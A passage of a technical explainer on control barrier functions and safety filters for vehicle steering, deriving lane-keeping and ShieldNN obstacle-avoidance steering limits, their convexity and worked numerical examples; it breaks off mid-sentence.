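When h is zero, the bracket is 1 and the car must steer right as hard as it can, which at parking speed means full lock. Any gentler angle takes it out of the set. As h grows, the car can steer less sharply, and once α₀h reaches the lateral speed V sin ψ, it may drive straight ahead.

Only a car that points towards the lane line is left with a single safe angle. If the point car is at y = W but points back towards the middle, every steering angle reduces y, so all are safe at that instant.

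A similar result holds beyond this simple model. In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026) study trajectories that only just stay safe. They show that, under some smoothness assumptions, such a trajectory touches the safety limit tangentially and uses controls at the extreme of their range on the way there. They use these trajectories to train a network that estimates the safe set for a car driven near the limit of its tyres' grip.

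Inside the maximal set, every steering angle is safe for an instant. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) gives the full set of safe controls in three cases. In the interior, every available control is safe. On the edge, which the paper defines as the boundary with the states that no control can save, only the controls that keep the system on that edge are safe. Beyond the edge, no control is safe.

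A set-based filter applies this rule directly, passing every command while the state is inside the set and taking over at the edge. For a controller that acts in steps, *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) defines a perfect filter as one that overrides a command if and only if the next state would lie outside the maximal safe set. This is the least intervention that still guarantees safety, but the commands can change abruptly. In Borquez and colleagues' simulation of a blimp among obstacles, a filter that switched to the strongest evasive control at the edge made the commands jump between their limits.

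### An angle that fails the condition may still be safe

The barrier condition therefore excludes many angles that would do no harm. How many depends on h and on α, as the limits calculated for the example car at 8 m/s show:

| Barrier function | α₀ (per second) | Least steering to the right |
|---|---|---|
| Ellipse | 1 | 4.3° |
| Ellipse | 10 | 1.9° |
| Ellipse | 17.3 or more | None |
| Turning circle at 0.3 g, point car | 1 | 1.4° |
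| Turning circle at 0.3 g, point car | 1.24 or more | None |

The car, its position and its heading are the same in every row, but a command of 2° to the right fails in the first row and passes in all the others. An angle that passes a valid barrier condition is safe as long as later angles also satisfy it. An angle that fails may still be safe, as in the opening example, where a car in almost the same state could safely begin with 2° to the right. Failing means only that the car is too close to the edge of a chosen set or would approach it faster than a chosen rate.

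A larger α₀ gives the network more freedom but leaves less time for the correction. For systems that move in steps, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, require the next value of h to be at least (1 − s) times the present one, with s between 0 and 1. At s = 1, the filter checks only that the next state is in the set, as a set-based filter does. As s approaches 0, it intervenes earlier and more gently. In the blimp simulation, setting the constant that corresponds to α₀ to 0.75 produced a winding, inefficient path, while setting it to 4 let the blimp pass fairly close to the obstacles. Vörös and colleagues used α₀ = 1 in their simulation and track tests.

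A predictive check instead tests whether the car can still continue safely after a command. Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021), in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, built a filter that makes this check for a miniature race car, and tested it with human drivers and with a neural network trained by imitation. At each step, an optimiser searches for a sequence of future commands that stay within their limits, keep the predicted car on the track, and bring it to a set of states within which a known controller can keep it. Among these sequences, the optimiser looks for the one whose first command is closest to the desired command. If the desired command can itself come first, it is safe and the filter applies it, apart from a small adjustment for smoothness. Otherwise, the filter applies the first command of the sequence it found.

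The command "straight ahead for a tenth of a second" passes this check for the example car because a safe continuation exists. The car drifts 4 cm further left during the command. By calculation, a right turn at 0.3 g then makes it parallel to the lane in another 0.14 seconds, and no corner comes within 14 cm of the lane line. The ellipse with α₀ = 1, by contrast, requires 4.3° of right steering immediately.

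Predictive filters can also reject safe commands, because they search only a limited range of continuations. The simplest ones test a single backup manoeuvre. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three filters of this family and finds that all three can override a controller that would have stayed safe on its own, because they assess its command by whether the backup manoeuvre works. Model predictive shielding tests what happens if the backup takes over after the next control step, while gatekeeper also tries later switching times. The paper proves that gatekeeper lets the controller act in every state where model predictive shielding does, and sometimes in others. Trying later switching times can help when a car is passing through a narrow gap, because the backup manoeuvre may fail in the gap but work once the car is through.

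The more permissive check needs more computation. Tearle and colleagues' filter solves an optimisation problem over a whole predicted trajectory at every step, whereas the lane ellipse needs one division and one comparison per command. The turning-circle barrier is a compromise for the lane, because its formula accounts for the outcome of the hardest turn and still gives the steering limit with a one-line calculation.

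## How ShieldNN computes the steering limits near an obstacle

The steering limit for an obstacle is derived in the same way as for a lane, by choosing a barrier function h, differentiating it, and solving the barrier condition for the steering. ShieldNN does this for a car whose centre of mass must stay outside a disc of radius r̄ around the obstacle.

In Ferlez and colleagues' worked example, r̄ is 4 m, ℓᵣ is 2 m and the slip angle β can reach 0.4636 radians (26.6°) to either side. The relative orientation ξ is positive when the obstacle is on the car's right, and a positive β steers left, away from it. An obstacle on the left gives the mirror image, so the calculations below use positive ξ.

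### A stand-off distance that depends on heading

The barrier function is

h = (σ cos(ξ/2) + 1 − σ)/r̄ − 1/r

where σ is a number between 0 and 1 that the engineer chooses. Setting h to zero and solving for r gives the stand-off distance:

r_min(ξ) = r̄/(σ cos(ξ/2) + 1 − σ)

The car is in the safe set when r is at least r_min(ξ). When the car points directly away from the obstacle, ξ is 0 and r_min is r̄. As the car turns towards the obstacle, cos(ξ/2) falls from 1 to 0 and r_min grows to r̄/(1 − σ). Since r_min is never less than r̄, the safe set never reaches inside the disc, whatever the value of σ.

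With σ = 0.48, the minimum safe distance from the obstacle is 4 m for a car facing away, 4.65 m for one side-on and 7.69 m for one head-on. A car 5 m away is therefore in the safe set if it is side-on but not if it is head-on. A head-on car needs more room because it keeps getting closer while it turns.

A barrier that ignored the heading would not work. Setting σ = 0 removes the heading and leaves h = 1/r̄ − 1/r. On the edge of the disc, the car then satisfies the barrier condition only if its centre of mass is not moving inwards. Steering can immediately turn the direction of travel by at most 26.6°, so no available steering angle is enough when ξ exceeds 116.6°. *Beyond Collision Cones* (Park, Kim and Panagou, 2025) describes barriers based on distance alone as myopic, and particularly unsuitable for vehicles that cannot move sideways.

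Because the formula uses cos(ξ/2), a car that points straight at the obstacle (ξ = π) can immediately reduce its stand-off by turning. The slope of cos(ξ/2) is steepest at ξ = π, so a small turn reduces the stand-off most there. The slope of cos ξ is zero at ξ = π, so if the formula used cos ξ, turning would not immediately reduce the stand-off, and the car would fail the condition at every available steering angle.

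This choice leaves a kink in h where the car faces the obstacle head-on. Both ξ = π and ξ = −π describe this orientation, but the slope of h has opposite signs at the two values because turning either way reduces the required stand-off distance. On the edge of the safe set, the car can therefore turn hard left or hard right but cannot go straight. The controller has to pick a side, and the turn then moves ξ away from the point where the required direction switches.

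### Differentiating the barrier

The chain rule gives dh/dt as (∂h/∂ξ)(dξ/dt) + (∂h/∂r)(dr/dt). The two slopes are

∂h/∂ξ = −σ sin(ξ/2)/(2r̄)

∂h/∂r = 1/r²

Substituting the obstacle form of the bicycle model for dξ/dt and dr/dt gives

dh/dt = v [ σ sin(ξ/2) sin(ξ − β)/(2r̄r) + σ sin(ξ/2) sin β/(2r̄ℓᵣ) + cos(ξ − β)/r² ]

The first term comes from the car's movement around the obstacle, which changes the direction to the obstacle. The second comes from the car's rotation, and the third from the change in distance.

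The example car is on the edge of the safe set, head-on to the obstacle at 7.69 m, with a slip angle of 24.1° to the left. The third term is negative because the car is still approaching. The other two are positive and cancel it, so h stays at zero for that instant. By calculation, the car's rotation supplies about four fifths of the positive total. With a smaller slip angle, h would fall below zero.

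Neither h nor its rate of change contains the acceleration command. Ferlez and colleagues note that their filter can therefore intervene only through the steering, which means it cannot brake for an obstacle.

### Why speed and distance drop out

The full barrier condition involves ξ, r, v and β. ShieldNN reduces it to ξ and β by a particular choice of α:

α(h) = K v_max h

Here v_max is the highest speed the proof has to cover, 20 m/s in the example, and K is a constant in units of "per metre". The theorem of Ferlez and colleagues states that if

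K ≥ max{1, 1/r̄} · (σ/(2r̄) + 2)

then dh/dt + α(h) increases with r at every distance from r̄ outwards, as long as ξ, β and v stay fixed and v is above zero and no greater than v_max.

A short calculation shows why. The derivative of dh/dt + α(h) with respect to r is

(1/r²) · [K v_max − v (σ sin(ξ/2) sin(ξ − β)/(2r̄) + 2 cos(ξ − β)/r)]

No sine or cosine exceeds 1, and r is at least r̄, so the inner bracket is at most σ/(2r̄) + 2/r̄. If K is at least that large, the whole expression cannot be negative. In the example, this bound is 0.56 per metre, whereas the theorem's is 2.06. The published constant is therefore larger than necessary, but the proof still holds.

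If a steering angle satisfies the condition on the edge of the safe set, at r = r_min(ξ), it also does so when the car is further out with the same relative orientation, because the left-hand side of the condition is at least as large there. Computing the safe angles on the edge therefore gives a set of safe angles for every distance.

On the edge, h and α(h) are both zero, so the condition reduces to dh/dt ≥ 0. The speed v multiplies every term of dh/dt, so it cannot change the sign. The distance r equals r_min(ξ), so it is no longer a separate variable. The condition therefore relates only ξ and β, and its boundary is a single curve.

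An angle that is safe on the edge is also safe further out, but the simplification rules out many other angles that are safe at those distances. Under the full condition with K = 2.06, a car travelling straight at the obstacle at 20 m/s can keep its wheels straight until it is 8.15 m from the centre. But the curve alone requires a slip angle of 24° whenever the car points at the obstacle, even at 100 m.

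The full condition is far less restrictive, but it leaves the car very little time to steer. A car at 20 m/s travels from 8.15 m to the edge at 7.69 m in 23 milliseconds, and in that time it must turn its wheels from straight ahead to nearly full lock. With K = 0.56, the condition begins to restrict the same car at 9.2 m, which gives it about 75 milliseconds. With a large K, the condition therefore depends heavily on the assumption that steering is instantaneous.

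A car whose controller works in discrete steps can also leave the safe set between steps. *EnergyShield* (Odema, Ferlez and colleagues, 2023) reuses the barrier for a car that sends some of its neural-network computation to outside computers. Its filter adds a safety margin by treating the car as ρ metres closer to the obstacle than it is. If this reduced distance falls below r_min(ξ), the filter applies full lock away from the obstacle. The paper proves that some positive ρ keeps the car in the safe set despite sampling and a one-step delay in estimating its state.

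### One interval, with a formula for its end

A few lines of trigonometry are enough to show that the safe steering angles at each ξ form an interval. Ferlez and colleagues write that the angles appear to do so but that this is difficult to show analytically, and they use an algorithm to check it for particular parameter values.

Let D stand for σ cos(ξ/2) + 1 − σ, so that 1/r_min = D/r̄. Multiply the condition dh/dt ≥ 0 by r̄²/v, which is positive, and expand sin(ξ − β) and cos(ξ − β). Collecting the terms gives

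P(ξ) cos β + Q(ξ) sin β ≥ 0

P = D² cos ξ + ½ σ D sin(ξ/2) sin ξ

Q = D² sin ξ + ½ σ sin(ξ/2) (r̄/ℓᵣ − D cos ξ)

The slip angle is always less than 90° to either side, so cos β is positive and dividing by it does not change the direction of the inequality:

P + Q tan β ≥ 0

As in the lane-keeping case, the condition sets a single threshold, here on tan β. Since tan β increases with β, the safe angles all lie on one side of a single angle. Limiting them to the range from −β_max to β_max leaves either one interval or no safe angles. This holds for every choice of σ, r̄ and ℓᵣ.

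When ξ is between 0 and π and the disc's radius is at least ℓᵣ, Q is positive. The threshold is then a lower limit:

β ≥ arctan(−P/Q)

For negative ξ, the mirror image of this formula gives an upper limit. At ξ = 0, Q is zero and P is 1, so a car that points directly away from the obstacle may use any steering angle.

Ferlez and colleagues published the paper at the American Control Conference in 2025, five years after its first version. According to the revised abstract, the set of safe controls for each state has a closed form, but the text gives no arctangent formula. It obtains the set from a small ReLU network that approximates the limit from the safe side. The method still needs the algorithm to establish that the set is an interval and that the lower limit is a concave function of ξ, a property that is not obvious from the formula.

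Intervals make it easy to handle several obstacles. Each obstacle gives its own lower and upper limit, and a steering angle is safe for all of them if it lies between the largest lower limit and the smallest upper limit. If no such angle exists, the revised method reports that the car's safety is no longer guaranteed.

The car may still be able to avoid a collision after that report. Suppose the example car has two obstacles ahead, one 60° to the left of its heading and the other 60° to the right, each 5.26 m away, which puts it on the edge of both safe sets. One obstacle requires a slip angle of at least 8.7° to the left and the other requires at least 8.7° to the right, so no angle satisfies both. Yet the car would clear each disc by about 56 cm if it drove straight on.

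### The limits in the worked example

The formulas give these values for σ = 0.48:

| ξ | Direction of the obstacle | Stand-off r_min | Lower limit on β | Front-wheel angle at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π/2 | Directly to the right | 4.65 m | −0.13 (7.7° right) | 15° right |
| 2π/3 | 60° right of straight ahead | 5.26 m | 0.15 (8.7° left) | 17° left |
| 3π/4 | 45° right of straight ahead | 5.68 m | 0.26 (14.9° left) | 28° left |
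| π | Straight ahead | 7.69 m | 0.42 (24.1° left) | 42° left |

At ξ = π, D is 0.52, sin ξ is 0 and cos ξ is −1. P is therefore −0.52², or −0.270, and Q is 0.24 × (2 + 0.52), or 0.605. The steering limit is arctan(0.270/0.605), or 0.42 radians.

If the obstacle is directly to one side, the car may steer slightly towards it. The limit passes through zero at a ξ of about 103°, and above that the car has to steer away. Below about 64°, the limit is lower than −β_max, so the barrier allows every angle the car can produce.

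A slip angle of 24.1° makes the centre of mass follow a circle of 4.9 m radius. At 20 m/s this requires a sideways acceleration of about 8 g, which no ordinary tyre can supply.

### How small σ can be

A smaller σ brings the head-on stand-off closer to the disc, but it also requires a sharper turn there. At ξ = π the limit becomes

tan β = (1 − σ)² / (½ σ (r̄/ℓᵣ + 1 − σ))

For the example car and disc this gives:

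| σ | Head-on stand-off | Least slip angle head-on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 5.7 m | 50° |
| 0.40 | 6.7 m | 35° |
| 0.46 | 7.4 m | 26.5° |
| 0.48 | 7.7 m | 24.1° |
| 0.60 | 10.0 m | 12.5° |

The car can produce a β of up to 26.6°, for which tan β is 0.5. Setting the formula equal to 0.5 gives 1.25σ² − 2.75σ + 1 = 0, whose solution between 0 and 1 is about 0.46. If σ is smaller than this, a head-on car on the edge of the safe set has no safe steering angle, so h is not a valid barrier function. Ferlez and colleagues use 0.48, just above the threshold. At this value the lower limit is highest at ξ = π, so every other relative orientation also has a safe angle.

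They also prove a general theorem that a valid σ exists for any car of this kind if the disc is large enough. Its sufficient condition is

(σ(1 − σ) + σ r̄/ℓᵣ) · sin(π/4 + β_max/2) · sin β_max ≥ 2

The example does not meet the theorem's condition, since the left-hand side is less than a quarter of the required value. With σ = 0.48, the disc would need a radius of about 21 m to meet it. The barrier is still valid, because the condition is stricter than necessary. The proof replaces D² with 1, whereas D² is only 0.27 for the head-on car. For discs of a practical size, an engineer has to check the parameters directly, with either the arctangent formula or ShieldNN's algorithm.

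### Why the car has to keep 7.7 m away and not 5.5 m

The distance of about 5.5 m from which a head-on car can just clear the disc follows from its turning circle. At full lock the rear axle follows a circle of radius R = 4 m and the centre of mass follows one of radius √(R² + ℓᵣ²), or 4.47 m. If the car starts at distance r, the centre of both circles is r + ℓᵣ from the obstacle measured along the car's line of travel, and R to the side. The path stays clear of the disc when

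√((r + ℓᵣ)² + R²) ≥ 4.47 + r̄

which gives r ≥ 5.47 m. The ShieldNN barrier requires 7.69 m, so it gives up about 2.2 m of usable space in front of the car.

Only 0.3 m of this comes from choosing σ = 0.48 rather than the smallest valid value. The other 1.9 m comes from the shape of the barrier. A car following the corresponding part of the edge of the maximal safe set has to hold full lock. A car following the edge of the ShieldNN set turns less sharply, so it needs more room. It starts with a slip angle of 24°, has eased to 15° when the obstacle is 45° to its right, and is steering straight when the obstacle is 77° to its right.

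The loss is smaller at other orientations and disappears only when the car points directly away from the obstacle. With the obstacle 45° to the right, a car at full lock clears the disc from 4.11 m, but the barrier requires 5.68 m. With the obstacle directly to the side, any position outside the disc is safe, but the barrier requires 65 cm of clearance.

ShieldNN does not guarantee the safety of a car that starts head-on at 6 m, because h is already negative there. The car would still clear the disc by 47 cm if it turned at full lock immediately.

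The analysis above is conservative only relative to the kinematic model. If a real car's tyres could supply 0.8 g sideways, the same turning-circle calculation would require a stand-off of about 10 m at 40 km/h and about 19 m at 72 km/h. The 7.7 m stand-off is therefore too short at those speeds for a car that avoids the obstacle by steering alone.

### A barrier that takes the speed into account

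For the bicycle model with limited inputs, Park and colleagues propose a barrier that does depend on speed and also covers moving obstacles. They start from the collision-cone method, which draws the two tangents from the vehicle to a circle around the obstacle and forbids any relative velocity that points between them. Under that rule the vehicle may never drive towards the obstacle, even slowly or from far away. When several obstacles surround the vehicle, their cones can rule out every direction even though there is free space nearby.

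Their replacement has a parabola as its boundary. Let v_x be the obstacle's velocity relative to the vehicle along the line from the vehicle to the obstacle, which is negative when the two are closing, and let v_y be the part across that line. The barrier function is

h = v_x + λ v_y² + μ

λ = k_λ d/|v_rel|

μ = k_μ d

where |v_rel| is the relative speed, k_λ and k_μ are positive constants that the engineer tunes, and d = √(distance² − r²), with r now standing for the combined radius of vehicle and obstacle. The term μ lets the vehicle approach while there is clearance, and λ v_y² gives it more freedom when it is moving across the line.

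For a stationary obstacle straight ahead, v_y is zero and v_x is −v, so the condition h ≥ 0 becomes v ≤ k_μ d. Doubling the speed doubles the clearance d the vehicle needs, whereas r_min(π) in ShieldNN is the same at every speed. The barrier condition also includes the acceleration command, so a controller can slow down as well as steer.

Park and colleagues prove that the barrier is valid with limits on both acceleration and slip angle, under three main assumptions. The vehicle's speed must stay above a positive minimum, which excludes stopping. The distance to the obstacle must stay above the combined radius by a fixed factor. The slip angle must be small enough for β to approximate sin β, and their equations also treat cos β as 1. At the 24° slip angle that ShieldNN requires when the vehicle faces the obstacle head-on, treating cos β as 1 overstates the closing speed by about 10%. ShieldNN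 avoids this error by keeping the exact trigonometric terms.

In simulation, their controller steered through up to 100 moving obstacles, in scenes where the cone-based controllers failed because no input satisfied all of the cone constraints. ShieldNN's proof does not apply to such scenes because it assumes each obstacle is a fixed disc.

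## Why the boundary curves are convex or concave

The lower steering limit in ShieldNN is concave. It rises as the car turns towards the obstacle, but more and more slowly, so it lies on or below each of its tangent lines. Ferlez and colleagues build their filter on this property.

"Convex" can also describe a region, which is convex if the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. A question about convexity may therefore concern the region of safe states, the set of safe steering angles in one state, or the way the steering limit bends as the state changes, and the answer can differ for each. In ShieldNN, the region of safe positions around the obstacle is not convex. The safe angles at each relative orientation form an interval, which is convex. As the orientation changes, the interval's lower limit follows a concave curve and its upper limit follows a convex one.

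### The region of safe states

A straight lane gives a point car a convex region. Plot the heading ψ along one axis and the lateral position y upwards. For a car pointing right, the upper edge of the safe region is flat, at y = W. For a car pointing left, it is

y = W − R(1 − cos ψ)

The second derivative of this curve is −R cos ψ, which is negative for headings below 90°, so the edge is concave over that range. It joins the flat part without a corner because both have zero slope at ψ = 0. The lower edge is the mirror image, so it is convex, and the region between the two edges is convex.

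In a calculation for the lane with 0.9 m of room, at 27.7 m/s and 0.3 g, a car 0.5 m left of the centre line and pointing 3.1° left can recover with about 2 cm to spare. So can a car on the centre line pointing 4.7° left. A car halfway between these two states, 0.25 m left of the centre line and pointing 3.9° left, has about 5 cm to spare.

The car's body makes the set of states that satisfy the four corner inequalities slightly non-convex. For example, the test car of Vörös and colleagues just satisfies them when it is parallel to the lane with its left side on the line, and also when it is on the centre line and pointing 15° left. In the state halfway between these two, its front left corner is about 1 cm over the line. The parallelogram that replaces these inequalities is convex, and so is the ellipse inside it.

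An obstacle has a much larger effect. If one car is 5 m west of the obstacle's centre and another is 5 m east, both are outside the 4 m disc, but the point halfway between them is the centre, so the region outside the disc is not convex. Staying in a lane means satisfying two limits at once, and the overlap of two convex regions is convex, whereas a car can stay outside the disc by being on any side of it.

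Whether the safe set is convex also depends on the coordinates. ShieldNN records the car's distance r from the obstacle and its relative orientation ξ, but not whether it is east or west of the obstacle, so the two cars on opposite sides can be the same point in a plot of ξ and r. In this plot, the safe set is the region above the stand-off curve r_min(ξ). The curve is convex because it is r̄ divided by a positive concave function, so the region above it is convex too.

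A concave barrier function guarantees a convex safe region, but a convex one does not. In *Control Barrier Corridors*, Arslan and Atanasov (2026) use the distance to an obstacle minus a safety radius as a barrier. This is a convex function of position, but the region where it is non-negative is the outside of a disc, which is not convex. The minimum of several concave functions is also concave, so an engineer can combine concave barriers for the two lane limits and keep the safe region convex. Convex functions lack this property, and Arslan and Atanasov show that merging several obstacle barriers into one, by a smoothed minimum or a product, often destroys their convexity. In their example, they could not use the merged barrier to identify a collision-free convex zone around the robot.

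### The safe steering angles in one state

At a single instant, the shape of the state region hardly affects the form of the constraint on steering. Paredes Salazar, Usevitch and Goel (2026), in *Convex Safety Filtering via Spectral Selection for Nonconvex Safe Sets*, note that if the input enters a continuous-time system linearly, the barrier condition is also linear in the input, whether or not the safe set is convex. The lane condition is an example, with a single threshold on tan δ. The ShieldNN condition also has a single threshold, on tan β.

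The exception is the kink in the ShieldNN barrier, where the car points straight at the obstacle. At the kink, on the edge of the safe set, the safe angles form two separate ranges, one on each side, and the filter uses the range that matches the recorded value of ξ.

Such splits become common when a controller judges an action by what happens over a time step. Suppose the ShieldNN car is 8 m from the 4 m disc, driving straight at it at 5 m/s, and a planner must choose one steering angle for the next 1.2 seconds. By calculation, a slip angle of at least 11.5° to either side clears the disc, and any smaller angle enters it. The car's slip angle is limited to 26.6° each way, so the safe angles run from 11.5° to 26.6° on either side. Slip angles of 15° left and 15° right are both safe, but their average is straight ahead, which leads into the disc.

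*Dynamic interval restrictions on action spaces in deep reinforcement learning* (Grams, 2023) describes the same effect for a drone that moves forward by a fixed distance at each step. Its possible next positions form a semicircle, and an obstacle across the middle leaves two disjoint intervals of directions. The split can also involve speed. *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (Roknilamouki, Ghosh et al., 2025) gives the example of a car at an intersection that can drive slowly and let the traffic pass, or accelerate hard and merge ahead of it. The actions in between are unavailable because they risk a collision.

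The split arises because a time-step condition applies h to the next state, so the shape of the whole obstacle matters, not just the slope of h at the current state. Paredes Salazar and colleagues derive the set of safe inputs for an obstacle with flat sides. The next position is safe if it lies beyond at least one side. Each side gives a half-space of safe inputs, and the full set is the union of these half-spaces. Squires, Odom and Kira (2025), in *Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars*, note that the search for the nearest safe command can become non-convex in this way even when the vehicle's equations are linear.

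A nonconvex safe set makes a filter harder to run. According to Paredes Salazar and colleagues, searching the whole set takes a solver a long time, while searching locally can return a command that violates the constraint. One remedy is to keep only a convex piece of the safe set at each step. Usevitch, Paredes Salazar and Goel (2025), in *Computing Safe Control Inputs using Discrete-Time Matrix Control Barrier Functions*, find the point of the obstacle nearest to the vehicle, draw a flat boundary there, and require the next state to stay on the vehicle's side of it. For a flat-sided obstacle, the later method of Paredes Salazar and colleagues picks the side that the vehicle is furthest beyond, so it doesn't need the nearest point. The choice can change from one step to the next without weakening the guarantee, but until it changes the vehicle cannot use the rest of the safe set.

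Another remedy is to apply the continuous-time condition with very short steps. Squires and colleagues cite a simulation that had to run at 200 steps per second to avoid collisions. They also found that it may not be worth searching for the nearest safe command. In their tests on simulated aircraft and on cars merging into a lane, even an override that was not designed to match the original command performed competitively, with no safety violations.

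### The straight limit and what bends it

The shape of ShieldNN's lower limit is easiest to understand by starting from σ = 0, where the condition on the edge of the disc is just cos(ξ − β) ≥ 0. For positive ξ this gives

β ≥ ξ − π/2

The limit is a straight line with a slope of 1, so each further degree the car points towards the obstacle requires one more degree of slip angle. The example car therefore reaches its maximum steering angle at ξ = 116.6°, well before the head-on state, where the line would require a slip angle of 90°.

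A positive σ adds terms for the car's rotation and its movement around the obstacle, both weighted by sin(ξ/2). With these terms, turning away from the obstacle can make up for some loss of distance. The weight is zero when the car points directly away from the obstacle and largest when it points straight at it.

The stand-off distance also grows as the car turns towards the obstacle, which strengthens the effect. The approach term in the condition is cos(ξ − β)/r², so the same inward speed contributes less when the car is further away. In the worked example with σ = 0.48, the ratio of the coefficient of the car's own rotation to that of the approach term rises from 0.46 at ξ = 90° to 0.72 at 120°, 1.12 at 150° and 1.78 at 180°.

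The credit for turning thus grows faster and faster, pulling the limit further and further below the straight line. One more degree towards the obstacle raises the limit by about 0.8° at about 64°, where the limit leaves full right lock, but by only 0.03° at the head-on state.

### Larger and smaller values of σ

The closed-form limit gives these values for the example car and disc, in degrees of slip angle. A positive angle means steering left, away from an obstacle on the right.

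| ξ | σ = 0 | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.48 | σ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0 | −1.0 | −7.7 | −9.0 |
| 120° | 30.0 | 27.5 | 8.7 | 4.8 |
| 150° | 60.0 | 56.1 | 19.6 | 12.1 |
| 165° | 75.0 | 70.6 | 22.7 | 13.1 |
| 180° | 90.0 | 85.3 | 24.1 | 12.5 |

At σ = 0.6 the curve reaches its peak of about 13.1° at roughly 167° and then falls slightly. A car with the obstacle 13° to the right of straight ahead has to steer a little harder than one that faces it directly, because the head-on car is further away, with a stand-off of 10 m. The curve is still concave, since a concave curve can rise and then fall. For this car and disc, the slope at the head-on state is zero when (1 − σ)³ = σ²/2, which gives σ = 0.5 exactly. Above that value the peak comes before the head-on state, so checking only the head-on state would miss the state that needs the most steering.

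At σ = 0.05 the curve is nearly straight. It exceeds the car's maximum slip angle at about 119°, so the barrier is invalid, as it is at σ = 0. The curve also isn't concave, because its slope falls to about 0.95 and then rises to 0.99 at the head-on state, bending the last part very slightly upwards. When σ is this small, the stand-off distance hardly grows, and the credit for turning levels off as the car comes to face the obstacle. In the limit of very small σ, the upward bend begins at 112.9°, where the required angle is still within the car's range.

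The formula therefore does not give a concave curve for every σ. For σ = 0.48 and σ = 0.6, the slope between limits calculated every 15° from 60° to 180° falls at each step. This does not prove concavity, because it checks only sampled points for one car and one disc. Ferlez and colleagues write only that the lower limit "generally appears to be concave", and they rely on their algorithm for the proof.

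### The mirror image

Since an obstacle on the left is the mirror image of one on the right, the upper limit u(ξ) follows from the lower limit l(ξ):

u(ξ) = −l(−ξ)

The minus sign inside the bracket reflects the curve left to right, which does not change how it bends. The minus sign in front turns it upside down, which makes a concave curve convex.

In the plane of ξ and β, the unsafe angles form two convex regions, one below the concave lower limit and one above the convex upper limit. The safe region between them is not convex. At σ = 0.48, for instance, 26° to the right is safe at ξ = 60°, and 25° to the left is safe at ξ = 180°. The midpoint of these two points, 0.5° to the right at ξ = 120°, is unsafe because the limit there is 8.7° to the left.

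### Tangents on the safe side

A tangent to a concave curve never passes below it. The safe angles are above the lower limit, so a controller that uses a tangent as its limit may reject some safe angles but never accepts an unsafe one. The same is true if the controller uses the lowest of several tangents at each ξ.

A few tangents are enough to approximate the curve closely. By calculation, three tangents that touch the σ = 0.48 curve at 75°, 120° and 165° are at most about 1.8° above it between the point where it leaves full right lock and the head-on state. To the left of that point, full lock is the limit. The upper limit is convex and the safe angles are below it, so its tangents are on the safe side too.

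Straight lines between points on the curve have the opposite effect, because these chords lie below a concave curve. A single chord from 90° to 180° would accept angles up to 6.7° below the limit at 135°. A lookup table with an entry every 15° and linear interpolation would be wrong by only about 0.2°, but on the unsafe side.

Tangents also work for one of the lane limits. When the point car heads left, the turning-circle barrier sets an upper limit on tan δ. At a fixed lateral position y, this limit is a convex function of the heading throughout the safe set, up to 90°, so its tangents lie below it, on the safe side. At a fixed heading, the limit is a straight line in y. But it is not convex in both variables together, so a plane that touches it at one state may allow unsafe steering angles at others.

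Arslan and Atanasov apply the same idea to positions. Their obstacle barrier is convex, so its tangents lie below it, and wherever a tangent is non-negative the barrier is too. Each tangent gives a half-plane of safe positions, and the half-planes for all the obstacles overlap in a convex safe zone around the robot. The zone is larger when the barrier uses distance instead of squared distance. For a robot 10 m from the centre of a disc of radius 4 m, the distance barrier gives a half-plane that touches the disc, while the squared-distance barrier gives one that begins 5.8 m from the disc's centre.

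Chen and colleagues use the concavity of the barrier function h itself to handle steering lag. Their h for the lane ellipse is a constant minus two squares, so its graph is an upside-down bowl. Let x be the car's present state and τ the lag, which is 0.3 seconds in their simulation. Their filter predicts the state

x̂ = x + τ dx/dt

and keeps h(x̂) from becoming negative. Since h is concave, its value at the predicted state is no greater than the tangent at the present state suggests:

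h(x̂) ≤ h(x) + τ dh/dt

The left-hand side is at least zero, so dh/dt ≥ −h(x)/τ. This is the ordinary barrier condition with α₀ = 1/τ, or about 3.3 per second. So if a car's present and predicted states both start inside the ellipse, both stay inside it.

Geometrically, the state always moves towards the predicted state, which is inside the ellipse, and a point in a convex region cannot leave it by moving towards another point inside. This reasoning would fail for positions around a disc-shaped obstacle, because the straight path between the present and predicted positions could pass through the obstacle.

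## How ShieldNN proves the limits and turns them into a filter

A filter built from tangents is safe only if the lower steering limit is concave, and the barrier is valid only if the car has a safe angle at every orientation. Ferlez and colleagues' ShieldNN verifier is meant to prove both conditions for one car, one disc and one value of σ at a time. A second program, the synthesizer, then builds the filter.

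### The three properties

Both programs use the function L(ξ, β), the rate of change of h on the edge of the safe set. A steering angle is safe there if L is not negative. L equals the expression P cos β + Q sin β from the derivation of the limits, times a positive factor.

With ξ plotted from −π to π on one axis and β from −β_max to β_max on the other, the points where L is zero form the curve that separates safe from unsafe angles. The verifier must prove three properties of this curve.

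The zero curve must meet the bottom edge of the plot, where the car steers right at full lock, at exactly one orientation ξ₀. In the worked example, with a 4 m disc and σ = 0.48, ξ₀ is about 64°. A root-finding routine can locate ξ₀ but cannot prove that it is the only crossing. Proposition 2 therefore splits the bottom edge just to the left of ξ₀. L must be positive everywhere to the left of the split. To the right, L must start positive, end negative at ξ = π and have a positive second derivative in ξ. The positive second derivative makes L convex, and a convex function that starts positive and ends negative crosses zero exactly once. With this split, the computer never has to determine the sign of L close to ξ₀.

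The check to the left of the split also shows that the barrier is valid. It proves that full right lock is safe at every orientation with the obstacle on the car's left. By symmetry, full left lock is safe whenever the obstacle is on the right, so every orientation has a safe steering angle.

The zero curve must also give exactly one limit β for each ξ from ξ₀ to π, and L must have no zeros between −ξ₀ and ξ₀. Proposition 3 uses a differential equation whose solutions follow the curves on which L is constant. If ξ keeps increasing along the solution that starts at the bottom edge, the curve cannot double back. It must leave the plot at ξ = π, because the single crossing on the bottom edge and its mirror image on the top edge rule out any other exit.

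Finally, the function must be concave. The verifier checks this by implicit differentiation, without a formula for the limit l(ξ). Since L(ξ, l(ξ)) is zero for every ξ, the chain rule gives the slope of the limit as

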